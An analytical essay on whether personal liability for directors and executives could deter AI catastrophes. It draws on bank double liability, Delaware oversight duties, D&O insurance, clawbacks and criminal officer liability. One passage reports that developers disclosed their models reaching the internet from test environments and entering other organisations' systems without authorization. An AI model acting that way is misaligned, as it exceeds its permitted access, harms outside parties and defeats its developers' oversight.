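The New England study covers a few hundred banks, while *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) covers about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression. Bank shareholders had ordinary limited liability in six of the sampled states, including New Jersey, Missouri and Virginia, and double liability in six neighbouring states, including New York, Kentucky and Maryland.

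Aldunate and colleagues compared eight pairs of neighbouring areas across state borders, because states differed in more than their liability rules. Both areas in a pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, since the regional Reserve Banks followed different policies in the crisis. The researchers used only pairs in which national banks, which had double liability everywhere, had failed at similar rates on both sides of the border, a sign that the local economies had suffered similar shocks. They also left out banks that had no counterpart of similar size across the border.

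They counted a bank as distressed if it closed, even temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to raise new capital after losses. By February 1933 this had happened to just under 29% of banks with double liability and about 37% of those with limited liability. Limited liability thus raised the rate of distress by 29%, and distress was more common under limited liability in all eight pairs. Using national banks to adjust further for local conditions widened the gap from 8.4 percentage points to about 10 but made it less statistically certain. Adjusting for all the other differences in state banking rules at once reduced it to 6.3 points.

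Takeovers account for most of the gap. Banks with limited liability were 69% more likely to end in a takeover and 20% more likely to close for good. Most of the banks taken over had probably lost a lot of money, since 84% of the takeovers with usable records involved writing down capital.

In 1928, before the crisis, the two groups of banks looked equally safe in their published accounts, with similar borrowing and cash. Aldunate and colleagues infer that the limited-liability banks had made worse loans, or had gambled more once losses began. Official reports on the closures support this inference, since they attribute far more of the extra closures to unpaid loans than to runs by depositors.

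The state laws exposed every shareholder to liability, so this study does not isolate the effect on managers. Aldunate and colleagues conjecture that most of the effect came from managers and directors, who usually held large stakes, and the New England results make that plausible.

### Depositors who watched less closely

*Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*, by Anderson, Barth and Choi, examined New York and New Jersey more closely and reached a different conclusion. It covered 302 banks outside the largest cities, all members of the Federal Reserve and subject to the same capital and reserve requirements. The 58 state-chartered banks in New Jersey had limited liability, and the rest had double liability. The paper measured the difference between state and national banks in New Jersey and subtracted the same difference in New York. From 1925 to mid-1929,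 it found that double liability had no significant effect on cash or capital. If anything, the estimates suggested that double-liability banks were slightly less safe.

They explain this by the behaviour of depositors. Before federal deposit insurance, depositors could discipline a reckless bank by withdrawing their money. Under double liability, they could claim part of the owners' wealth if the bank failed, so they had less reason to watch it.

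Some invented numbers illustrate their model. Suppose a depositor can withdraw $1 now or receive $1.25 later if the bank survives. A careful bank survives 95% of the time and a reckless one 70%. If depositors would get nothing after a failure, a depositor who hears bad news about the bank should withdraw once they are more than 60% sure that it is reckless. If the owners would have to pay depositors 25 cents on the dollar after a failure, that threshold rises to 80%. The owners' liability therefore makes a reckless banker less likely to face a run, which can cancel out some or all of the caution that comes from having more to lose.

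Evidence from the Depression fits this account. New Jersey's limited-liability banks lost about an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months, and this extra loss was about as large as the median bank's entire loss. They also paid higher interest on deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them riskier.

The two studies of the Depression disagree less than they seem to. Both found that balance sheets looked similar beforehand. Aldunate and colleagues believe the extra risk lay in the quality of loans, on which Anderson and colleagues had no data, and 58 banks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The studies mainly disagree about why limited-liability banks lost more deposits. Anderson and colleagues attribute it to depositors having less protection, and Aldunate and colleagues to the banks being in worse condition. Both could be right, but the reports blaming bad loans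 favour the second explanation.

The New England study largely avoids the problem because a marriage law changed what a bank president's household could lose, while the other shareholders still owed depositors as much as before. Depositors' protection therefore barely changed, and the comparison comes close to isolating the manager's own incentives. The evidence that exposing managers reduces risk is fairly good, but that on exposing shareholders in general is more mixed. Grossman, cited by Aldunate and colleagues, found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises.

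Anderson's objection also has less force for AI. The people an AI disaster would hurt have no deposits to withdraw, so executive liability could hardly make them less watchful. But regulators and business customers might relax if they assumed that a chief executive with a fortune at stake must already be careful.

### From a bank president to an AI executive

Unlike ordinary shareholders, whom limited liability protects, the bankers could lose more than their shares. Röell (2026) argues that deferred pay in shares increases risk-taking at banks, because shareholders and managers together shift losses onto creditors and taxpayers. According to research that Koudijs and colleagues cite, banks whose managers owned more shares did worse in the 2008 crisis, but such banks were less likely to fail in the crisis of 1893, under double liability. An AI founder with billions of dollars in company stock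 is in the position of the 2008 managers. The evidence from bankers who were personally liable would apply to the founder only if the law could also take the founder's other property.

The biggest obstacle is the size of the possible losses. The median New England bank had about $200,000 of paid-in capital, so a president with a 12% stake could owe roughly $24,000 more after a failure. The median household wealth of an unprotected president was about $65,000 before debts, so he could usually pay, though painfully, and what he owed was proportional to his share of the bank. No executive has a fortune on the scale of a $2 trillion AI disaster. Even if every owner of the $200 billion company in the earlier example faced double liability, the $5 billion precaution would be worth only $2 billion to them.

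Bank failures were common enough for a president to expect a crisis during his career. The threat of losing their own property influenced bankers who could see others being ruined. AI executives have no such examples, which makes it easier for them to treat a small chance of catastrophe as zero.

The historical evidence is therefore most relevant to smaller AI accidents. The Future of Life Institute's model bill starts at $1 billion of property damage, which some founders could pay themselves. The company could often pay it too, but personal liability would still give a manager who does not share the company's losses a reason to take care. Like double liability, the bill's rule for hands-on managers does not depend on fault. In modern banking, by contrast, *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar, 2018) reported that companies reclaimed bonuses only after clear wrongdoing.

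AI executives would try to protect their property, as bankers have. In 2009, the year after Lehman Brothers failed, its former chief executive Dick Fuld sold a $13.5 million house in Florida to his wife for $100, according to VoxEU. The New England acts denied protection to property that a husband had transferred to his wife, and a law for AI executives would need a similar rule. Regulators in the 1870s enforced liability strictly, but they collected only 41% of what they demanded from shareholders of failed national banks.

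None of these studies tested the threat of prison, but they offer slightly more evidence on the threat of losing one's job. Koudijs and colleagues cite a study by Schoenherr, which found that managers took more risk after a Korean reform let them keep their posts when their firms went bankrupt. This suggests that a ban from the industry could deter an executive whose money the law cannot reach, at least if they expect any accident to happen while they are still in charge.

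## Directors' duties in Delaware, and the insurance that protects directors

Directors of a modern American company normally owe money only if they breach a duty, whereas the New England bankers owed money when their banks failed even if they had done nothing wrong. Delaware law defines directors' duties for most large American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, because they chose to incorporate there. Directors sit on the board, which hires and supervises the officers who run the company day to day. A chief executive is usually both a director and an officer.

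The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves, before they decide, of "all material information reasonably available to them", according to a 1985 Delaware ruling quoted in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026). Courts treat only gross negligence as a breach of this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and to put the company's interests before their own.

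Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted loyally and on good information. Unless a stockholder can rebut that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. One reason for the rule is that judges know how a risky decision turned out, which the directors could not know when they made it. Another is that stockholders who spread their money across many companies want each company to take risks.

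In 1985 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. They settled for $23.5 million, though an insurer and the buyer paid nearly all of it. The case alarmed boards, and in 1986 Delaware let companies add a charter clause that cancels directors' liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. Almost every large company now has one. A 2022 amendment let companies protect senior officers in the same way, but not from suits brought on the company's behalf, so a grossly negligent head of safety could still owe the company damages. No charter clause can cancel liability for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law.

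### The duty to watch

Caremark was a health care company that paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after it gave doctors money to refer patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which its directors paid nothing. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists, and he called a claim for failing to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court made this oversight duty part of the duty of loyalty, so charter clauses do not protect a director who breaches it.

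A stockholder has to show that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. The directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2019). This is much harder to prove than a breach of the British reasonable-steps test. TSB's technology chief, Carlos Abarca, asked too few questions about a supplier's letter, and a Delaware court would almost certainly not have called that bad faith.

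The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, must also show, before the court considers the facts, that too many directors were incapable of deciding impartially.

Both hurdles mattered in the case of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products spread listeria in 2015 and killed three people. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court noted that the stockholder needed eight partial directors and that the lower court had counted only seven. It counted a former finance chief as the eighth because he owed his career to the Kruse family, which ran the company and had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him.

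The oversight claim alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no set process for hearing about food safety. Warnings reached managers but not the board. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations, but according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court held that nominal compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Managers reported to the board on operations and could mention food safety if they chose. That was not enough, according to JD Supra, because the duty would be "a chimera" if managers could decide whether the board heard about an essential risk.

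The Boeing ruling in 2021 followed the same reasoning. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors go forward.

In 2023 a judge held that officers owe the oversight duty too, within their own areas, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. An AI company's heads of safety and security would have the same duty to gather information and pass warnings upward. This matters because they usually know about a problem long before the board does.

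| Case | Alleged failure | Outcome | Money for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark (1996) | Not stopping illegal payments to doctors | Settlement | None from the directors |
| Blue Bell (2019) | No board-level monitoring of food safety | Claim went forward, then settled | $60 million |
| Boeing (2021) | No board-level monitoring of aircraft safety | Claim went forward, then settled | $237.5 million, from insurers |
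| McDonald's (2023) | Ignoring complaints of harassment | Court recognised officers' duty but dismissed the claim against the directors | None reported |
| Meta (2025) | Breaking a federal privacy order | Settled on the second day of trial | $190 million |

No court in these five cases found after a trial that a director had breached the oversight duty. The recent settlements are large enough to get a board's attention, but they come from the small minority of suits that survive a motion to dismiss. JD Supra called the Blue Bell settlement a rare example.

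### Where the money goes

Directors owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, and the damages go to the company. The Blue Bell suit was about money that stockholders lost when the company closed its plants, ran short of cash and had to sell new shares on bad terms. The people who got listeria would have had to sue Blue Bell separately. Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX crisis at about $20 billion, so the settlement recovered roughly 1% of the stockholders' loss and nothing for the families of the 346 people who died.

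In the earlier example, a $200 billion company refuses a $5 billion precaution that would halve a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. Refusing leaves its stockholders $4 billion better off, so when the directors decide, they have not injured anybody to whom they owe a duty. Delaware law would let them buy the precaution, because the business judgment rule protects cautious boards as well as reckless ones, but the law gives them no reason to buy it.

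If the disaster happened, the company would be insolvent, and a bankruptcy trustee could pursue the company's claims against the directors for the benefit of its creditors, including the victims. But even if the trustee collected $300 million from the directors' insurers, the victims would get about 1.5 cents for every $100 of harm.

Victims can also sue an executive directly for a wrong the executive took part in, and limited liability is no defence. A mother whose son killed himself after using a chatbot from Character Technologies sued the company, its two founders and Google. The case settled, so it did not establish how closely an executive has to be involved to be liable. That will often be difficult to decide at a large developer, where hundreds of people shape a model and the chief executive may only approve its release.

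### A board that overrules its safety team

Suppose the head of safety at the $200 billion company tells the board that the company's next model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and asks for the $5 billion precaution. The finance chief explains that refusing would leave stockholders $4 billion better off. After an hour's discussion, the directors vote to release the model without the precaution.

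If no AI safety law applies, a stockholder's suit would very probably fail. The directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, so the business judgment rule protects them. Even if they had been grossly negligent, the charter clause would cancel the damages. The oversight claim fails too, because the reporting system brought the warning to the board, which then made a decision.

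Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the oversight duty to business risks. In 2009 they rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had allegedly gone two years without discussing cybersecurity, but the company had not broken any law. By this reasoning, a 1% risk of killing many people outside the company would also count as a business risk, as long as taking it was lawful.

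Developers can cross that line even without a safety statute. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Computer crime laws generally require intent, so these may not have been offences, but a board that ignored another such report would find it hard to argue that the subject was purely commercial.

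Verdicts can have a similar effect. Petrin describes how, after a jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms, John Coates of Harvard asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do with that finding. Directors who do nothing after their company loses such a case will find it hard to claim they had no warning. This reasoning applies to harms that recur, such as addiction or bad medical advice, but not to a catastrophe that has never happened.

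If SB 53 applies, and the company's published safety framework, which it must follow, promises the precaution for any model this dangerous, then the directors have voted to break the law. Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion, wrote in 2011, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The directors could not defend the violation by showing that it was profitable. They would lose the protection of both the business judgment rule and the charter clause, and if the disaster then destroyed the company, they could in theory owe the whole $200 billion.

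SB 53's penalties are small and fall only on the company. Delaware's duties make the law a considerably stronger deterrent because they add the risk of personal liability for directors, and any legislature that passes a safety law gets this added deterrent without having to write it into the law. The duties also punish boards that prefer not to know about safety problems. Once safety is a matter of legal compliance, directors who give the safety team no way to report to the board are in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors.

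But the extra threat is weak because it is harm-based. If there is no disaster, the company has saved $5 billion and paid at most a small fine, so a stockholder has little to recover. Refusing the precaution raises the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. Suppose one such disaster in ten ended with a director losing a personal fortune of $20 million. Refusing would then add $10,000 to that director's expected losses, less than most directors earn for attending a meeting. A careful board could avoid even this threat by rewriting the framework before it votes, since SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the reasons.

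### Public benefit corporations and who can sue them

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

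The public benefit corporation form changes what directors may do more than what they must do. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as allowing a board to pursue the interests of both stockholders and other affected people. The board in the example could buy the $5 billion precaution and say openly that it did so to protect people outside the company. An ordinary board would have to argue that the precaution benefited stockholders in the long run. The difference is greatest when someone offers to buy the company. An ordinary board that has decided to sell for cash must seek the best price, while the board of a public benefit corporation can turn down the highest bidder as unsafe.

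The balancing duty poses little legal risk to a board that refuses the precaution. A court will accept any informed and disinterested decision about the balance unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Since 2020, Delaware law has also provided that failing to balance properly is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter says so, so the usual charter clause can protect directors from damages. A court could still order the board to reconsider.

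People affected by the company cannot sue over the balance its directors strike. Anthropic has explained that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders", and that this pushes directors to put stockholders' finances first. Not every stockholder can sue over the balance either. SoftwareSeni, a software company that has written about AI listings, gives the threshold as 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock if that is less. A stockholder in an unlisted company worth $200 billion would need $4 billion of shares. A listing would cut that to $2 million, which many pension funds and some individuals could afford.

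Anthropic has added another mechanism, a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects and removes a majority of the board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. For a director worried about keeping the post, removal by the trust is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The filing also gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

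Fortune describes a legal paper that warns of another danger, "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which people appointed to protect a mission harm investors and also defeat the mission. The name refers to the ice cream company, where Unilever agreed to install independent directors when it bought the business in 2000. Fried, who co-wrote the paper, does not think that OpenAI's conversion solved the underlying problem.

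OpenAI's structure gives public officials a means of intervening that Anthropic's does not, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the business, and state attorneys general supervise charities. On 16 November 2026, California sued the Foundation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The suit is about harm to outsiders, unlike any suit a stockholder could bring over directors' duties.

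### What a listing and the White House accord add

Blue Bell was a privately held company, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, yet its stockholders sued. The oversight duty therefore already applies to unlisted AI developers. But these developers don't have many stockholders who have a reason to sue and no personal connection to the founders. Listing brings in such stockholders, along with law firms that look for these cases.

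Going public also brings the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates and more disclosure. Under the Securities Act of 1933, every director is personally liable to investors if the document offering the shares contains a material misstatement, including one about the company's safety practices, unless the director made a reasonable investigation. This rule is stricter than the oversight duty because investors don't have to prove bad faith. But it compensates only people whose shares fell in price, so directors would owe nothing under this rule for a false safety claim that never hurt the share price.

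Anthropic's filing describes it as a "controlled company" because the founders and the trust hold most of the voting power. Nasdaq will let it opt out of some rules on independent directors that protect stockholders, but it must still have an independent audit committee. Companies can also incorporate outside Delaware. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for stockholders who want to sue on the company's behalf.

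All of the leading American developers have promised some board oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). Mascellino lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls over its models, an internal team to check them, and an outside auditor. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these and make sure the company fixes the problems.

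The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

Such a committee may still affect directors' liability in Delaware. A board that had one could hardly face the claim brought against Blue Bell's directors, that they never tried to monitor safety. But the committee would put warnings in front of named directors and into the minutes, which stockholders can demand to see. A director who received three reports of the same unfixed weakness would find it much harder to claim ignorance. The committee would therefore remove one kind of oversight claim but strengthen the other, that directors ignored warnings. That trade is probably good for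 safety. The committee would help more if the company had to publish the reports or send them to a regulator, because a stockholder who sees the minutes may be happy with a dangerous decision that made money.

### Who pays in the end

Indemnification is the company's promise to cover its directors' and officers' legal costs and liabilities. Delaware allows a company to pay an executive's defence costs, settlements, judgments and fines in a suit by an outsider, as long as the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Companies usually pay the lawyers during the case, and the executive promises to repay the money if the executive turns out not to be entitled to it.

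In suits on the company's behalf, however, the company may cover the executive's legal costs but not a settlement or judgment. Otherwise the company would be paying itself, as Boeing would have done in the suit against its directors.

Delaware lets a company buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance against liabilities that the company could not itself cover. One part of a typical policy, called Side A, pays the individuals directly when the company is unable or not allowed to. This is how insurers paid the whole $237.5 million in the Boeing case. The company buys the policy, so its stockholders pay the premiums for insurance against claims that belong to them.

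Policies exclude deliberate fraud, crimes and illegal profits, but usually only once a court has established them in a final judgment. Until then the insurer keeps paying the directors' lawyers. Nearly all cases settle before a final judgment, and both sides have reason to settle, since a stockholder who proved deliberate fraud at trial might lose access to the insurance money. The board that voted to break SB 53 would therefore probably be covered if it settled. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insuring directors against fraud.

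As a result, directors rarely pay. The law professors Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. The best-known were at Enron and WorldCom, where the companies were bankrupt and the losses exceeded the insurance. Baker and Griffith interviewed people throughout the directors' and officers' insurance business and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered, though in principle they might deter recklessness by charging reckless boards more.

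There are sensible reasons for this protection. An outside director might earn $300,000 a year for part-time work, and no careful person would accept an uninsured risk of owing $200 billion for that pay. Without insurance, the seats would go to people who had nothing to lose or didn't understand the risk. But that doesn't justify insuring every kind of penalty, because a fine that a regulator sets as a percentage of someone's income will not ruin them.

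British law forbids companies to indemnify directors against criminal fines or regulatory penalties, and it also bans financial firms from paying or insuring their employees' FCA fines. Abarca therefore had to pay his £81,620 fine himself, while Boeing's directors paid nothing towards a settlement that followed 346 deaths. In its settlements, the American securities regulator similarly makes people promise not to seek reimbursement of their penalties. An AI law that fines executives would need an explicit ban on both reimbursement and insurance, or the company would end up paying the fine.

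### Taking back pay

Executives are easier to deter with money the company still holds or can reclaim by contract. The company can hold back deferred pay for some years and cancel it, or use a clawback to recover pay the executive has already received. Neither measure requires proof of a crime, and ordinary D&O insurance offers little protection against them because they are not payments to a third party.

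The sums can exceed any that courts have made directors pay. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee and let him keep his severance package. It later found evidence of other such relationships, which he had denied, sued him, and in 2021 recovered cash and shares worth more than $105 million. The case was unusually clear because he had lied to the board about his own conduct.

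American law requires clawbacks of executives' bonuses only when a company's accounts were wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the SEC recover a chief executive's or finance chief's bonus if misconduct led the company to correct its accounts. Since late 2023, stock exchanges have also had to require listed companies to reclaim, after a serious correction, any excess bonus paid to executives in the previous three years, whoever was at fault. The company may not compensate the executives for the loss.

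A safety law could copy this design by requiring executives to return the bonuses tied to a model's release if the developer had to withdraw or correct a material claim about the model's safety. This rule would be based on conduct, but by the earlier arithmetic, an executive with $50 million to gain and a 20% chance of getting caught would need $250 million at stake to be deterred. Some AI executives have that much unpaid stock, but most managers below them would not.

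Deferring pay in shares can reward risk, as it can at banks, whereas deferring it in cash that the executive forfeits after a safety breach discourages risk. If the board were responsible for reclaiming the pay, directors who approved a dangerous release would have to punish the chief executive for carrying it out. A regulator with the power to order the clawback would be more reliable. Clawbacks do not affect a founder who takes no bonus and already owns a $10 billion stake outright.

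### Petrin's case for company-level accountability

Petrin expects AI to shift the law's focus away from individuals. Traditionally, a company is liable because the law attributes to it a wrong committed by one of its people. An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended or foresaw, so there may be no individual wrong to attribute. Petrin would make companies directly responsible for meeting an objective standard of care, and points to American cases that already treat the combined knowledge of many employees as the company's own. Managers would become stewards who maintain good systems and controls, and in the long run their personal fault would "play a marginal role".

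This argument is persuasive for many kinds of accidents. If a chatbot gives one customer in a million harmful advice, searching for a guilty manager is a waste of time, and the company can easily pay. Petrin's survey of the case law supports this view, since courts have generally asked how a company designed, tested and supervised its system. AI companies also have far more money than they did when Trout doubted that some startups could absorb a $20 billion judgment. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026.

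That would still cover less than 7% of a $2 trillion disaster, even if none of it went towards the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Petrin's proposal assumes that the party it holds responsible can pay, which is false for the largest risks. Petrin also doubts that strict liability for AI in general is justified, so the proposal would leave some harms without compensation even when the company is solvent.

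People still make decisions about an AI system even when its behavior is hard to foresee. Someone told the directors in the example that the model could help make a virus, and they understood the warning before they voted. They didn't need to predict any particular output. Decisions to start a training run, release a model or overrule a safety team are few, deliberate and easy to document. Petrin accepts that harm can generally be traced to corporate failures in areas such as testing and deployment, and that true gaps in accountability are probably rare.

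Courts aren't yet moving in Petrin's direction on managers' duties. In a 2026 case about the former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment, an Australian judge considered how boards may use AI to digest their papers. Petrin quotes the judge's conclusion that judgment "rests with directors, not machines", and that directors cannot plead that they were unable to cope with the volume of information. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees and chosen experts, but Petrin observes that such provisions do not cover AI tools. For now, a director who accepts an AI-written safety summary without question has less protection than one who does the same with a summary from staff.

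That could change if AI systems come to run most of the safety testing and write most of the reports, and do both better than people. A court might then call it unreasonable for a director to overrule them. Someone would still choose which system does the testing, what it tests for, and who may switch it off. Petrin's stewards would be responsible for these choices, much as a British senior manager is responsible for a bank's technology. More likely, liability will come to depend less on whether an executive made the right decision about a particular model and more on whether the executive built an organisation able to make it, which is also a question of personal fault.

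## Officers punished for accidents: US food and drug law and South Korea's workplace safety law

Delaware law holds directors liable for failing to oversee their company only if they consciously neglected that duty. But under American food and drug law, a court can convict an executive who knew nothing of the offence. Since 2022, South Korean prosecutors have also been able to charge chief executives over deaths they neither intended nor directly caused. Both laws allow prison sentences, which insurance can't cover.

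### The power to prevent an offence

The American rule is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone knew of the violation. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that resold manufacturers' drugs under its own label. A jury convicted him but could not reach a verdict on the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943, reasoning that people cannot check the safety of their own medicines, so the act put the burden on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

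The Court refused to list the jobs that created such a relation and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to be sensible. It gave more guidance in 1975, in the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written to Park about insanitary conditions in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse as well. When the FDA wrote again, Park consulted the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. The next inspection found improvements, but also more food contaminated by rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, saying that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive.

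The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury had not been required to find any wrongful act by Park, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it, six to three. Prosecutors must show that the officer's position carried the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so. Officers must look for violations and set up measures to prevent them. The 1970 letter counted against Park because mostly the same people ran sanitation in both cities, so he had reason to doubt them.

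An officer can argue in defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, since the act does not require the "objectively impossible". The officer must produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. A president whose supplier sent contaminated goods with forged test results might succeed with this defence if no practical check would have caught the forgery.

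Prosecutors did not have to show that Acme's food had made anyone ill. The doctrine punishes conduct whether or not it causes harm, so the threat of prosecution does not shrink when disasters are rare.

### Three months for the egg producers

Jack DeCoster controlled Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company's eggs sickened as many as 56,000 Americans with salmonella in 2010. Katten's *DeCoster Decision What Food and Beverage Companies Need To Know* reports that the company paid a $6.8 million fine and admitted bribing an inspector. Investigators also found rodent infestations and falsified records. The DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and their plea agreements stated that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000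 fine.

They appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison for someone who did nothing wrong personally. Business groups filed a brief in support that accepted fines for such offences but not imprisonment, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* page. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Murphy (2016), in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, wrote the main opinion, which held that the statute did not require knowledge of the violation and that three months in prison was not grossly disproportionate. The maximum for this offence is a year. Beam, in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, dissented, objecting to prison without proof of a guilty mind.

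The Chamber reads the ruling as based on the trial judge's finding that the DeCosters had been negligent. If that is right, the courts have not settled whether an officer who took reasonable care could go to prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### What knowledge adds to the sentence

Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, whose products infected more than 700 people with salmonella in 2008 and 2009, nine of whom died. Prosecutors had emails showing that Parnell knew about positive tests and late results, and in one he told staff to "just ship it". The company had also sent customers false certificates saying that the peanuts were clean. In 2014 a jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and shipping adulterated food with intent to mislead. He was sentenced to 28 years, over a hundred times as long as the DeCosters' sentences.

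American food law removes only part of the reward for not knowing, though Park's case is often taken to have removed all of it. Suppose an executive intends to ship whatever the tests show and faces a 20% chance of conviction whether or not they read the results. They would pay $500 million to avoid the long sentence they would get if they had read the results, and $50 million to avoid the short one they would get if they hadn't. Reading the results raises their expected penalty from $10 million to $100 million, so they still save $90 million by not reading them.

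Prosecutions under the doctrine are rare, though nobody publishes a count. Three executives of the company behind the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 and avoided prison, though the government then barred them from federal health programmes for years. Four executives of Synthes, which had tested a bone cement on patients without permission, served between five and nine months in prison. In 2010 the FDA said that it would bring more such cases, but no large increase followed. Prosecutors also use the doctrine as a fallback when knowledge is hard to prove. They first charged Paul Kruse, the chief executive of Blue Bell during its listeria outbreak, with covering it up. The jury could not agree, and in 2023 Kruse pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid $100,000.

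### What a South Korean chief executive must do

South Korea had 828 deaths from workplace accidents in 2021, a rate of 4.31 per 100,000 workers. The rate in 15 western European countries was 1.46 (Kang 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). Before the new law, prosecutors usually charged plant managers rather than the chief executives who set safety budgets.

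The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), in force since 27 January 2022, places four duties on the person who represents and has general control over the business, or who is in charge of safety with comparable authority. They must set up and run a safety system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, carry out government orders, and manage the company so that it complies with other safety laws. They also owe these duties to contractors' workers where the company controls the workplace.

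If a breach leads to a death, the chief executive faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both, and the company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The chief executive can be convicted without having known about the particular hazard. Korean courts generally require that the executive was willing to leave the duty undone, but someone who never set up a safety system can hardly deny that.

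At first the act covered only businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. In January 2024 it was extended to another 830,000 workplaces after an attempt to postpone the change failed, as Asia Economy's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk* reported. Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

### Twenty-three deaths at a battery factory

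On 24 June 2024, lithium batteries exploded at a factory belonging to Aricell, south of Seoul, and the fire killed 23 workers. Three batteries had exploded there between late 2021 and early 2022, and another from the same production run caught fire two days before the disaster. Aricell moved the other batteries from that run into the workshop and stacked them in bulk. It had written rules for assessing risks but had carried out no assessment since 2023.

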